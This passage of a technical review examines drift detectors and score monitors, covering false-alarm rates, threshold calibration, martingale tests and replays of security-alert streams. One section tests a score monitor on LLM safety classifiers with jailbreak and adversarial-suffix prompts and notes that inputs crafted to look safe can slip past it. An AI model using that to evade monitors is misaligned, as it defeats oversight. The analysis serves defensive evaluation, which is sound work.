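*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reported worse results. It compared detectors that use labelled errors with detectors that use only inputs. On artificial streams with an abrupt change, the label-free detectors flagged 10% to 41% of the batches before the change, while ADWIN, which uses labelled errors, flagged none. These percentages are rough because the team used ten random versions of each stream, each with only two drift-free batches. The team also excluded every detector that missed a drift, and detectors that never miss one tend to raise alarms easily.

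On two real streams, most of the label-free detectors flagged every batch before the known change. For electricity prices, however, the reference data covered almost a year and each test batch covered one week. A week in April differs from a whole year, so many of these alarms may have correctly detected a seasonal difference. A real stream with one documented change cannot be assumed to be free of drift before that change.

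### A score monitor on four safety classifiers

Leong tested a trigger that applied the sliding KS test described earlier, with windows of 100 or 200 scores. The scores came from four classifiers that screened prompts to language models for harmful content. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have 8 to 9 billion.

Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts. The next 300 came from one of five shifted collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreak prompts from public databases, and harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes. Four classifiers, five shifts, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs. Leong paired every run with a null stream of 500 harmless prompts, and counted a detection as "control-validated" only if the monitor fired after the change and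 did not fire on the null stream.

| Classifier | Control-validated detection | False alarms on null streams | Mean delay, fastest to slowest type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 90.0% | 2.0% | 25 to 35 prompts |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.0% | 3.0% | 28 to 94 prompts |
| ShieldGemma | 84.5% | 8.0% | 28 to 86 prompts |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 9.5% | 24 to 37 prompts |

Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) were control-validated detections. The monitor never missed a shift, and the other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms. The monitor fired before the change in 68 of them and on the null stream in 45, with 7 runs counted in both groups.

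These rates apply to very short streams. The monitor could raise an alarm only during the last 300 scores of each null stream with the shorter window, and the last 100 with the longer one. Across all the null streams, it raised 45 false alarms in 160,000 monitored scores, or about one per 3,600. At that rate, an operator handling 100,000 prompts a day would get about 28 false alarms daily. This is a crude extrapolation, because some of the alarms probably came from an unlucky reference sample, and a monitor with a typical reference might run much longer without a false alarm. But it suggests that a rate of 2% to 10% per stream is far too high for a busy service.

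Leong set each threshold for a 3% false-alarm rate using only 50 null streams. The true rate at such a threshold averages nearly 5%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Chance error in the thresholds could therefore explain most of the spread from 2.0% to 9.5%, and the ranking of the four classifiers may mean little. Leong mentions this possibility but did not test it. The calibration streams also shared prompts with the null streams used to measure false alarms, so rates on new traffic could be higher.

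Real traffic is more varied than prompts from one dataset. Leong ran the DeBERTa monitor on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The mixture was still milder than real traffic because Leong had removed the harmless prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

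Leong also tested CUSUM on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong does not reconcile these results and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness.

The detection rate of 86.8% needs to be interpreted as carefully as the false-alarm rates. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that recognised the harmful ones would produce the jump in scores that triggers the monitor. Leong states that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long examples the classifier saw only the harmless text around the harmful passage. A high detection rate here also does not extend to every kind of harmful input, since inputs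 crafted to look safe to a classifier can fail to trigger its score monitor.

### Setting thresholds on null streams

The most direct remedy for statistical false alarms is to run the trigger on streams without drift and raise its threshold until the false alarm rate is acceptable. A threshold set this way accounts for overlapping windows and the shape of the score distribution, which textbook thresholds often do not. It is reliable only if the streams are numerous, long and similar to real traffic.

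In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured false alarms on streams of 20,000 inputs without drift, using four detectors that rely on labelled errors. At default settings, ADWIN raised false alarms in 18% of runs, Page–Hinkley in 13%, DDM in 65%, and EDDM, a variant of DDM, in every run. Some of these alarms may have been responses to real improvement, because the classifier kept learning, which would have lowered its error rate.

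Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on a set of null streams. Among the settings tried, none did so for DDM or EDDM. One did for Page–Hinkley, but with that setting it missed every change on SEA, an artificial stream whose labelling rule changes. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes on SEA both before and after calibration. Avoiding false alarms on null streams can therefore mean missing real drift, at least when the changes are small.

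An alternative is to choose the average run length first and derive the thresholds from it. Ackerman and colleagues used a change-point model that does this. Their earlier method had applied a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two samples by rank, to one sliding window after another without allowing for the repetition. The change-point model works as follows:

1. At each time t, it tries every split of the history into an older and a newer part, much as ADWIN does.
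2. It computes a two-sample test statistic for each split and keeps the largest, W_t.
3. It raises an alarm if W_t exceeds a critical value h_t.

The critical values come from simulations and rise with t, so that the chance of a false alarm at each check, given that none has happened yet, is always α. The mean wait for a false alarm is then 1/α checks. At the customary α of 5%, a false alarm occurs every 20 checks on average, so the operator has to choose a much smaller α. Even with a mean wait of 10,000 checks, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 is about 10%.

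Ackerman and colleagues observed in 2020 that most drift detectors offered no such control, and some later work still doesn't. Tan divides the training data, a reference set and the new data into small batches, measures how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch, and applies a paired t-test to the differences. On simulated data without drift, the seven methods compared had false-alarm rates of 3% to 6%, which 100 simulations can't distinguish from the nominal 5%. These rates are for a single test. At 5% per test, a company that tested every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

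### Tests that stay valid at every step

Martingale tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream. The betting test described earlier, which raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, is a martingale test. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) dates the first attempt to detect changes with conformal martingales to 2005. They were attractive because CUSUM and similar methods need strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed using such a test to decide when to retrain a model.

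A conformal martingale converts each score to a p-value based on its rank among reference scores. If the new scores come from the same distribution as the reference, every p-value is about equally likely. Leong's version multiplies the wealth by 0.3 × p^(−0.7) for each new score. A typical score with p = 0.5 roughly halves the wealth, while an unusual one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. These factors average 1 if the distribution has not changed.

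A single martingale reacts slowly to a late change because its wealth has shrunk to almost nothing by then. Leong therefore starts a new one at every step, keeps the latest 50 running, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000. With the same settings for all four classifiers, this scan martingale raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of the 200 streams without drift per classifier. But Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores that served as the reference, which makes the test easier to pass.

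Restarting also breaks the lifetime guarantee. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* explains that the bound holds for one process and does not automatically cover the maximum of many. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) restores the guarantee by weighting each possible starting time τ, with weights that sum to 1, and monitoring the weighted sum of the processes. This slows the detection of late changes. With weights of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), for example, a process that starts with the first score has to reach 40 to raise an alarm on its own, while one that starts with the 100,000th has to reach 200 billion. Because wealth grows exponentially after a lasting change, the later process takes about seven times as long to raise an alarm, which may be tolerable.

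The same problem recurs each time the operator updates the classifier after an alarm and starts a new monitor. Oda notes that a lifetime guarantee requires dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among the successive monitors, for instance in proportion to 1/r² for the r-th monitor. If the total is 5%, the first monitor gets 3% and the tenth only 0.03%. An operator who expects to update the classifier for years may be better off limiting false alarms per month than trying to avoid ever having one.

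These guarantees also rest on conditions that real traffic often violates:

- **Known reference.** Leong simulated the betting test on null streams of 500 scores. When the test used the true mean score, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.8%. When it used a mean estimated from 500 scores, the rate was 1.0% to 4.5%, and with 2,000 scores it was 0.2% to 2.2%.
- **No bursts.** In Leong's scan martingale, one score beyond the whole reference range multiplies the wealth by about 14. Three in a row are enough for an alarm. That would be an extraordinary coincidence among independent prompts, but it would happen all the time in bursts of near-identical security alerts.
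- **Stable estimates.** Oda re-implemented WATCH, a martingale monitor that reweights inputs to allow for mild covariate shift. Two of five fresh null streams set it off at every threshold Oda tried, which Oda attributes to unstable weights.

Being valid at every step doesn't make a test more sensitive. When Leong gave the KS monitor and the betting test the same 500 reference scores, KS detected abrupt shifts after 28 prompts on average and the betting test after 36. The scan martingale did much worse on the larger classifiers when harmful prompts arrived gradually and made up only part of the traffic. When their final share was 20%, it detected 13% of the shifts for Llama Guard 3, compared with 97% for KS.

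### Why harmless-shift alarms remain

All of these methods limit how often a trigger fires when the score distribution has not changed. A harmless shift changes that distribution, so the guarantees no longer apply and a good test should fire. In the earlier example where group A's share of traffic grows harmlessly, making δ a million times smaller only delays ADWIN's alarm from about 170 new scores to about 320.

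Representative reference data can reduce false alarms from harmless variation that the operator has already seen, such as a normal mixture of code and creative writing. But recalibrating on that data raises the threshold for every kind of shift, so a harmful change of the same size may also go undetected. New kinds of harmless variation will still set off the trigger. A reference that follows recent traffic would adapt to them, but also to slow degradation.

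In Oda's experiments, every detector that Oda managed to calibrate raised an alarm on a stream with pure covariate shift. Retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels on that stream and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda's own monitor detected no change in the relation between inputs and labels, so it used none of those labels for retraining. However, the monitor needs labels to check that relation, and when they arrived 1,000 inputs late, it detected changes 1,000 inputs later.

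## Replays of security-alert streams

A replay feeds recorded alerts to a classifier in their original order and reveals a label only when the system requests it. The recording includes a label for every alert, so researchers can count every attack the system missed. Keeping the original order also preserves bursts and quiet periods, which shuffling would remove.

Ndichu and colleagues tested both versions of their alert-screening system this way, PACT in May 2026 and STRAL in October. They revised the system so heavily that they say the two versions' results are not directly comparable. STRAL's results include a count of the individual attacks that updates gained or lost.

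### The recorded alerts

PACT ran on two public datasets of staged attacks. One, BOTSv1, comes from a 2016 competition for security analysts. Splunk's *Boss of the SOC Scoring Server, Questions and Answers, and Dataset!* describes it as a record of two attacks by a fictitious hacktivist group on a fictitious company, Wayne Corp. The replayed stream has 3,370,940 events over 29 days, with the attacks concentrated in 47 minutes. The error rates that Ndichu and colleagues report imply about 32,500 attack events, or about 1% of the stream.

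The other is the Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Alert Data Set* (AIT-ADS), which contains about 2.66 million synthetic alerts from three detection systems, Wazuh, Suricata and AMiner. It covers eight scenarios, each with an attack in several steps, such as scanning, password cracking, privilege escalation and data theft. Normal behaviour, such as logins and software updates, causes many false alerts. PACT's replay used 487,156 events, of which about 5,700 were attacks.

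The classifier flagged a much larger share of harmless events in the replays than in cross-validation. In cross-validation, it flagged 0.015% of them on AIT-ADS and 0.065% on BOTSv1. In the replays, without updates, it flagged 0.95% and 2.7%, which is 64 and 41 times the cross-validation rates and left many false positives for updates to remove. Some of this gap may come from how the team split the data, since the BOTSv1 cross-validation did not keep training and test events in time order.

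### The controller's settings

ADWIN runs with δ = 0.002. After an alarm, the controller requests labels for 1% of its 5,000-event buffer, or about fifty events, split evenly between those closest to the decision threshold and those with the highest scores. Each update adds ten trees and starts a cooldown of 2,000 events with no further updates. Updates do not change the decision threshold.

The ensemble starts with 100 trees and can't exceed 500, so the controller can make at most 40 updates. This limit keeps scoring fast, but a long stream can use up all the updates early.

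The replay supplies labels immediately, which no security team could do. At 10 to 20 minutes per label, ten analysts working in parallel would need 50 to 100 minutes to label a batch of fifty. The BOTSv1 burst would end before the classifier could be updated with any labels from it. The 2,000-event cooldown is much shorter than the labelling time. It lasts about 25 minutes at the stream's average rate and about three minutes during the burst.

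### PACT's results

The team compared PACT with the frozen baseline and two other strategies. The periodic strategy doesn't use ADWIN. Every 10,000 events, it labels randomly chosen events and updates the classifier on them. The other strategy also labels and updates on randomly chosen events, but only when ADWIN raises an alarm. The results for the three updating strategies are medians over three random seeds.

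| Stream | Strategy | FP/1M | Missed attacks | Labels | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOTSv1 | Frozen | 27,023 | 3,280 | 0 | 0 |
| BOTSv1 | Periodic, random labels | 316,540 | 0 | 2,000 | 40 |
| BOTSv1 | ADWIN, random labels | 999,455 | 0 | 782 | 16 |
| BOTSv1 | PACT | 21,271 | 3,280 | 382 | 8 |
| AIT-ADS | Frozen | 9,532 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| AIT-ADS | Periodic, random labels | 9,532 | 41 | 2,000 | 40 |
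| AIT-ADS | ADWIN, random labels | 16,590 | 37 | 682 | 14 |
| AIT-ADS | PACT | 5,467 | 45 | 532 | 11 |

On BOTSv1, PACT removed 19,203 of the frozen classifier's 90,213 false positives, or about 50 per label. On AIT-ADS, it removed 1,957 of 4,589, or about four per label. If providing a label takes about as long as dismissing a false positive, labelling saved much more time than it took on both datasets.

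With ADWIN's alarms and random labels, the classifier ended up flagging practically every event in BOTSv1, and so it missed no attacks. The decision threshold probably contributed to this failure. It had been chosen to maximise F1 and was 0.00000595, or about six in a million, so an update that multiplied an event's odds by six could raise its score from one in a million to above the threshold. Ten new trees can easily do that, and the controller did not adjust the threshold afterwards.

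The periodic strategy used 40 updates on both streams, the most the tree limit allows. At one update per 10,000 events, it would have reached the limit after 400,000 events, and no further updates would have been possible for the remaining almost 90% of BOTSv1. Ndichu and colleagues attribute its failure on this stream to the attacks arriving in a short burst. Both explanations could be true. A few batches full of attacks could have pushed the scores up, and the limit would then have prevented later batches from bringing them down.

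Raising the threshold is a simpler way to reduce false positives, and it needs no new labels. Ndichu and colleagues tested this with the highest threshold that caught at least 95% of the attacks in the last part of the training data. On BOTSv1, false positives fell to 28 per million, but missed attacks rose from 3,280 to 22,273. On AIT-ADS, false positives fell to 536 per million and missed attacks rose from 41 to 319. They conclude that moving the threshold is not an acceptable remedy on these streams. That seems premature, because they tried only one stricter threshold per stream, and on BOTSv1 it was about 60,000 times the original. A threshold in between might have done as well there as PACT, which removed only a fifth of the false positives and missed no additional attacks.

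### Which alerts to label after an alarm

PACT and the strategy with random labels use the same trigger but may get different alarms, because their updates change the scores that ADWIN monitors. For the matched-trigger test, the team therefore recorded the alarm times from one PACT run and replayed them with four query rules.

| Query rule | BOTSv1: FP/1M | Missed attacks | Labels | AIT-ADS: FP/1M | Missed attacks | Labels |
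|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 999,822 | 0 | 1,222 | 22,013 | 34 | 872 |
| Closest to threshold | 27,023 | 3,280 | 532 | 9,532 | 41 | 722 |
| Highest scores | 21,739 | 3,280 | 482 | 8,701 | 152 | 672 |
| Half of each (PACT) | 21,271 | 3,280 | 482 | 6,148 | 101 | 672 |

Updates triggered at identical times range from a modest improvement to a classifier that flags everything, so whether an update helps depends very little on the alarm.

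Labels close to the threshold had no effect by themselves. After 11 updates on BOTSv1 and 15 on AIT-ADS, the false-positive rates and the numbers of missed attacks were the same as for the frozen classifier. This is probably because events near such a low threshold are almost all harmless and already score close to zero. When a harmless event scores six in a million, the classifier's error is only that small amount, so new trees have almost nothing to correct.

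The highest-scoring events alone account for 92% of PACT's reduction in false positives on BOTSv1 but only a quarter on AIT-ADS, where the mixture matters more. High-scoring harmless events are the worst false positives, and labelling them gives the classifier examples of where it is overconfident.

PACT's query rule is poorly suited to finding attacks that the classifier misses. Half of the labels go to the highest-scoring events, which will rarely include an attack that scores far below the others. Random selection finds such attacks when they are common in the buffer. The classifier's error on each one is close to 1, so the new trees raise its score steeply and can also raise the scores of similar harmless events. This would explain why random labels removed the missed attacks on BOTSv1 but added so many false alarms, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

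The test does not hold the number of updates constant. On BOTSv1, random selection produced 25 updates and PACT's rule only ten, because the controller discards duplicate queries and waits until it has 32 labels before updating. Random selection therefore had more chances to damage the classifier.

The chosen labels are also unrepresentative. In the original PACT run on BOTSv1, 266 of the 382 labels (70%) were attacks, although attacks make up only 1% of the stream. Training on such a batch can inflate the scores, and the batch cannot be used directly to estimate recall or calibration.

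Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patching the Blind Spots*, found a similar problem with a fraud classifier that combined boosted trees with a random forest and was trained on eBay data. The training data contained only transactions that earlier filters had approved, while the evaluation used a small group that eBay had approved regardless of score. One cautious round of further training lowered recall by 7.7 percentage points at equal precision, the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent. With 100 further rounds, the classifier did not reach the original's precision at any tested cut-off. Qu and colleagues attribute this to how the training data were selected, which no choice of learning rate can correct.

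Mixing older labelled examples into each batch is a common way to keep an update from changing the classifier too much. When Ndichu and colleagues did this with a store of the latest 512 labelled examples, false positives on AIT-ADS rose from 5,467 to 15,186 per million, and missed attacks rose from 45 to 107. On BOTSv1, false positives rose to 28,046 per million, above the frozen baseline. The stored examples came from the same selective queries, so they may have repeated the bias instead of reducing it.

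### The recall cost on AIT-ADS

PACT missed 45 of the roughly 5,700 attacks in the AIT-ADS stream, only four more than the frozen classifier. Overall recall was about 99.2% for PACT and 99.3% for the frozen classifier. Yet the team reports that PACT's average recall fell from 82.37% to 72.24%.

The lower figures come from a different average. The team repeatedly computed recall over the latest 10,000 events throughout the stream, then averaged the results from all windows that contained at least one attack. A window with two attacks counts as much as one with two thousand. If the classifier misses one of the two, that window's recall is 50%.

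This average can be the more informative of the two. A scan may set off thousands of alerts, while a later step such as privilege escalation may set off only a few. Missing those few would hardly affect overall recall, but an analyst might then overlook the most serious part of the attack. But an analyst who investigates the scan may find the later steps anyway. Recall for each attack step would be more useful than either average.

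The matched-trigger test also suggests that the numbers are fragile. With PACT's own query rule and alarm times recorded from a PACT run, the classifier missed 101 attacks instead of 45. The replay differed only in which alarms led to updates, because of details such as cooldowns and discarded duplicates. Differences of a few dozen missed attacks between strategies on this stream therefore mean little. PACT's identical results across all three random seeds are weak evidence of stability, because its query rule chooses nothing at random.

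### Updates around the 47-minute attack

On BOTSv1, PACT missed the same number of attacks as the frozen classifier. Ndichu and colleagues explain that most of its updates fell outside the 47-minute burst and so did not change decisions within it. The burst lasts only 0.1% of the recording, and ADWIN can respond to any large enough change in the mean score during the rest of the 29 days. It can also fire after the burst, when the scores fall back to normal. An update at that point can still use the attacks, because they remain in the buffer for another 5,000 events, but it comes too late to catch any of them.

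Timing probably does not fully explain the missed attacks. When the team used random labels at PACT's alarm times, missed attacks fell from 3,280 to zero, so at least one alarm must have come before the first of those attacks. Either PACT made no update at that point, or its update left the attacks below the threshold.

Unchanged recall on this stream is weak evidence about the next attack, because no attacks follow the burst to test the updates made after it. Most of PACT's measured benefit on BOTSv1 could come from suppressing ordinary traffic that resembles the last batch of false positives, and we can't tell from this stream whether that also suppresses new attacks.

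### Lost and gained detections

STRAL's largest changes came on the NAD-CD stream, where the frozen classifier performed poorly. The system used 2,000 labels. The total number of attacks and the precision in this table are calculated from the reported figures.

| NAD-CD, sampled stream | Frozen | STRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, of about 16,080 | about 5,805 | about 6,477 |
| Recall | 36.11% | 40.29% |
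| False positives | 1,400 | 3,517 |
| Precision | 81% | 65% |

The rise in recall understates how much the set of detected attacks changed. STRAL detected 3,000 attacks that the frozen classifier had missed, but it missed 2,328 that the frozen classifier had detected, or 40.1% of the original detections. The net gain was 672 attacks, along with 2,117 more false positives. F1 does not reflect even the net gain, since it comes to about 0.50 for both classifiers.

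Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call such losses security regression. For one set of attacks, the change in recall is

change in recall = share gained − share lost.

On NAD-CD that is 18.7% − 14.5% = 4.2 percentage points. An update that gained 4.2% and lost nothing would have the same effect on recall, but an operator would probably much prefer it. Customers may reasonably expect the system to still catch a threat it caught last month, and analysts may have stopped watching for that threat by other means.

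In experiments with Android malware, Ghiani and colleagues found that as much as 3% to 6% of malware went from detected to missed after an update. The NAD-CD loss is larger, but it accumulated over a series of updates, so the figures are not directly comparable. Ghiani and colleagues roughly halved their losses with a training penalty that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's, especially on examples the old model classified correctly. STRAL's updates add trees without such a penalty.

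Losing a detection also doesn't necessarily mean missing an intrusion. If one intrusion sets off 500 alerts, an analyst may need to see only one. The 2,328 lost detections could all belong to intrusions that STRAL still detected through other alerts, or STRAL could have missed some intrusions entirely. The count of individual alerts isn't enough to tell which.

The changes were much smaller on the other three streams, two of AMiner alerts and one of Wazuh alerts. On the AMiner streams, STRAL reduced false positives from 14 to 11 and from 6 to 5, and kept every detection of the frozen classifier. These reductions of 21.4% and 16.7% amount to three alerts and one alert. A single update requires at least 32 labels, so labelling took more work than it saved within the recording. On Wazuh, a version of STRAL with the Guard check reduced false positives from 522 to 471 but lost two of the frozen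 classifier's detections.

### Guard

Guard checks each candidate against past labelled data, so an unnecessary alarm can waste labels without damaging detection. An accepted candidate can still do some harm, as the two lost detections on Wazuh show.

On the sampled NAD-CD stream, Guard rejected all 71 candidates, so the classifier and its detections did not change. The system used 3,550 labels, which would take analysts roughly 600 to 1,200 hours at 10 to 20 minutes per label. On the full stream, Guard accepted one of 511 candidates, and the system used 25,550 labels, or roughly 4,300 to 8,500 hours at the same rate.

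The system used 3,550 labels with Guard and 2,000 without it, probably because of the tree limit. At 50 labels per update, 2,000 labels correspond to exactly 40 updates, after which the ensemble is full. A rejected candidate adds no trees, so with Guard the system could keep requesting labels until the end of the stream. A limit on labels, or on consecutive rejections, would have prevented most of the extra labelling.

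A correct alarm can still lead to a rejected update. Fifty labels may be too few to train a good candidate, even if the classifier has degraded badly. The examples chosen for labelling may also be unhelpful. The frozen classifier missed almost two thirds of the attacks on this stream, so it had much room for improvement, but a query rule that favours high scores may have selected few of the missed attacks.

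Guard can even reject a candidate because it has adapted correctly. In the earlier example, a company ends its contract with a firm of outside testers, whose probes are labelled "harmless" in the past data. A candidate that has learned to flag such probes will produce false positives on those data, and Guard may reject it for that reason. Past labels are useful for checking whether an update has forgotten old attacks, but they are a poor test of whether it fits new conditions. A fairer check would also include a random sample of recent events, although the sample would have to be large if attacks are rare.

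A candidate can also pass Guard after a statistical false alarm, because ten more trees happen to improve an imperfect classifier. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often this combination of labels, training and checking produced an acceptable candidate, not the share of alarms that were correct.

### Alarms that updates cause

A lasting shift in a frozen classifier's scores must come from the inputs. Once a system updates the classifier, the update can also cause a shift, because new trees can change the score of every event. ADWIN may then detect a difference between the old and new classifiers' scores even though the alerts are the same as before.

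Suppose ADWIN's window contains 5,000 scores from the old classifier, each either 0 or 1, and 1% of them are ones. An update raises the share of ones to 3% on the same kind of traffic. With δ = 0.002 and the variance form of the cut, ADWIN raises an alarm after about 5,300 new scores. The controller then requests another fifty labels and trains another update, which can shift the scores again.

A cooldown of 2,000 events delays this alarm but doesn't remove its cause. In STRAL, ADWIN receives no scores during the cooldown, so unless the system clears the window, it still contains the old classifier's scores when monitoring resumes. If the system kept sending scores to ADWIN during the cooldown and ignored its alarms, ADWIN could drop the old scores, but in this example 2,000 events would not be enough.

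Updates can also stop a trigger from firing. If an update pushes all scores towards the same value, a new kind of attack may no longer change their mean. The BOTSv1 runs suggest that updates altered the alarms considerably. With random labels, the controller made 25 updates at PACT's alarm times but only 16 when ADWIN monitored the scores of its own updated classifier. Part of this difference may be due to how the replay handled cooldowns, since PACT's own rule also made ten updates instead of eight in the matched test.

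The problem also affects triggers that use labelled errors. *Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (2025) notes that ADWIN also responds when a model's error falls, which often means that the model is adapting well. A trigger on labelled errors can check whether the error rose or fell, but a change in the mean unlabelled score does not show whether the classifier has improved.

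The operator can separate the two causes without labels. After each update, the system can score the 5,000 buffered events with both the old and the new classifier. Any difference in the scores comes from the update, because the events are identical. The system can then fill ADWIN's window with the new classifier's scores, so that the next alarm compares old and new events under the same classifier. The operator can also keep the frozen classifier running in the background and monitor its scores, though these become less relevant as the deployed classifier diverges from it.

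Guard rejected all 71 candidates in its run on sampled NAD-CD, so the classifier never changed and none of the alarms behind those candidates came from an update. Each alarm was a response to a change in the alerts or to random variation.

Acting on unnecessary alarms can itself do harm. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, studied this on artificial streams with one abrupt change in the relation between inputs and labels. Their classifiers learned continuously and restarted from scratch at every alarm. More false alarms correlated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of stream, classifier and detector, and with lower error in two. Even repeated alarms close to the true change correlated with higher error in 12 of the 29 combinations they could test, and with lower error in two. These correlations may not be causal, because a detector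 that monitors errors will also fire more often when a classifier is doing badly for some other reason.

This seems to conflict with Gower-Winter and colleagues' finding that frequent alarms tend to help. The difference may be whether the classifier also learns between alarms. More alarms keep a classifier up to date if it learns only after them, but if it learns continuously, an alarm mainly makes it discard what it has learned, which helps only after a severe change. STRAL falls in between because it learns only after alarms, but from fifty unrepresentative labels.

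### How well the trigger itself works

Neither PACT nor STRAL matches individual alarms to measured changes in recall. The replays therefore test the trigger, query rule, update and optional check together as a loop, and don't show how often an alarm follows real degradation or how often degradation occurs without an alarm.

The comparison between strategies doesn't isolate the trigger's contribution either. Ndichu and colleagues describe the periodic strategy as PACT without the score-shift trigger, but it also labels random events instead of using PACT's query rule. They didn't test a scheduled strategy with PACT's query rule and the same number of labels. If such a strategy had removed as many false positives as PACT, the ADWIN trigger would have added nothing.

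The closest available comparison is between the two strategies with random labels, where the schedule had a lower false-positive rate than ADWIN on both datasets. The rates were 9,532 per million for the schedule and 16,590 for ADWIN on AIT-ADS, and 316,540 and 999,455 on BOTSv1. This is weak evidence against the trigger, since the schedule used more than twice as many labels and both strategies performed very badly on BOTSv1. But it doesn't suggest that ADWIN picked better moments to update.

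Researchers could use the recordings to test directly whether an alarm is evidence of harm. They would run ADWIN on the frozen classifier's scores, so that updates don't interfere, and compare the classifier's recall and false-positive rate in the 10,000 events before and after each alarm, then do the same at randomly chosen times without alarms. If, for example, recall fell by at least five percentage points after 30% of the alarms but after only 10% of the random times, an alarm would be some evidence of harm, whereas equal shares would make it no evidence.

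BOTSv1 is unsuitable for the recall part of this test because nearly all its attacks fall in one 47-minute burst. Recall is therefore undefined for most of the stream, and most alarms have no earlier recall value for comparison. AIT-ADS spreads its attacks more widely, so at least some of its alarms have attacks both before and after them.

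## Evidence from real streams and deployed systems

The replayed alert streams came with a label for every event but no record of when the traffic changed, and almost all real data lack such a record. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set time after a drift as a true detection, later alarms within that time as repeats, and all other alarms as false. Sorting alarms this way requires knowing when the drifts happened, so researchers working with real data use substitutes.

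The most direct substitute is to compare a frozen classifier's accuracy before and after each alarm. This measures degradation itself, but it requires a long labelled record, and few studies do it. Many more report accuracy after retraining, even though that measure favours triggers that raise alarms often.

Some studies check triggers against outside knowledge, such as the date COVID-19 reached a hospital or a fraud analyst's judgement of whether an alarm points to a real event. This can show that a trigger responds to events people care about. It can't reveal events that both the trigger and people missed, and an important event may leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

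Researchers can also reorder real data, as they did with the insect recordings. This gives them real measurements with known times of change, but they decide how often and how abruptly conditions change, as they do with planted drift.

### Seven input detectors on eleven streams

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested seven label-free detectors on eleven data streams. Five of the streams were insect recordings, and the others included electricity prices, weather records and poker hands. All seven detectors monitor inputs, not scores, so the results apply to score-shift triggers only indirectly.

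Only one stream, the insect recordings with abrupt temperature changes, had both known drift times and stable periods in between. For that stream the team computed the Mean Time Ratio (MTR):

MTR = (mean time between false alarms / mean time to detection) × (1 − share of drifts missed)

A detector that fired at random would get about 1, because its average wait for an alarm is the same whether or not anything has changed. The table shows the best setting of each detector.

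| Detector | What it compares between old and recent inputs | MTR | Mean delay, in inputs | Inputs between false alarms | Drifts missed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Whether a classifier can tell them apart | 104.6 | 92 | 20,664 | 3 |
| BNDM | Each feature's distribution | 33.7 | 146 | 4,927 | 0 |
| SPLL | Fit to a model of the old inputs | 31.2 | 133 | 5,185 | 1 |
| CSDDM | Distributions within clusters | 10.6 | 220 | 2,328 | 0 |
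| OCDD | Share of outliers | 7.9 | 340 | 3,348 | 1 |
| IBDD | Mean squared difference | 7.0 | 211 | 2,451 | 2 |
| UDetect | Average spread of the features | 4.7 | 248 | 1,446 | 1 |

D3 has by far the highest ratio, yet it missed three of the five drifts. It leads because its false alarms were rare, with a mean gap of 20,664 inputs between them. The stream has only 52,848 inputs, so D3 raised just two or three. An operator who worries about missed degradation would probably prefer BNDM, which found all five drifts. The figures are optimistic for every detector, because Lukats and colleagues tried dozens of settings for most of them and the table shows the best, chosen in hindsight.

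Detectors with bad settings often failed completely. UDetect never fired in 45% of its runs, and OCDD fired at fixed intervals in 38% of its runs, regardless of the data. The team removed these runs before comparing the detectors.

For the other ten streams, the team had to use the accuracy of a decision tree that learned continuously and restarted from scratch at each alarm. IBDD gave the best accuracy on five of the eleven streams, and no other detector led on more than two. More alarms generally meant higher accuracy, until the restarts left the tree with too little data. Accuracy is almost useless for judging drift detection on a stream sorted by class. On one such stream, of object images, the best result was 81%, but always predicting the previous input's class would have been right about 90% of the time.

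On the abrupt insect stream, Lukats and colleagues checked whether detector settings with a better MTR also gave better accuracy. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.47 to 0.47 across detectors. (They label these values R², but some are negative, so they must be ordinary correlations.) For D3 it was −0.33, so the settings that detected drift better tended to produce slightly worse classifiers. The study didn't measure whether a frozen classifier had lost accuracy before each alarm, which someone deciding whether to pay for labels would want to know.

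The team also reported lift-per-drift, which divides the gain in accuracy over a classifier that is never updated by the number of alarms. This measure favours detectors that rarely fire, and its baseline makes the bias worse. The baseline tree learned from only the first 1,000 inputs, while the tree it was compared with kept learning throughout, so the measure counts gains from ordinary learning between alarms as gains from the alarms. On one insect stream, D3 achieved a lift of 37 percentage points per alarm. Two or more alarms would have required a total gain of at least 74 points, but no tree on that stream exceeded 70% accuracy, so D3 must have raised only one. Most of the gain probably had nothing to do with that alarm's timing.

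### How much harm input changes do

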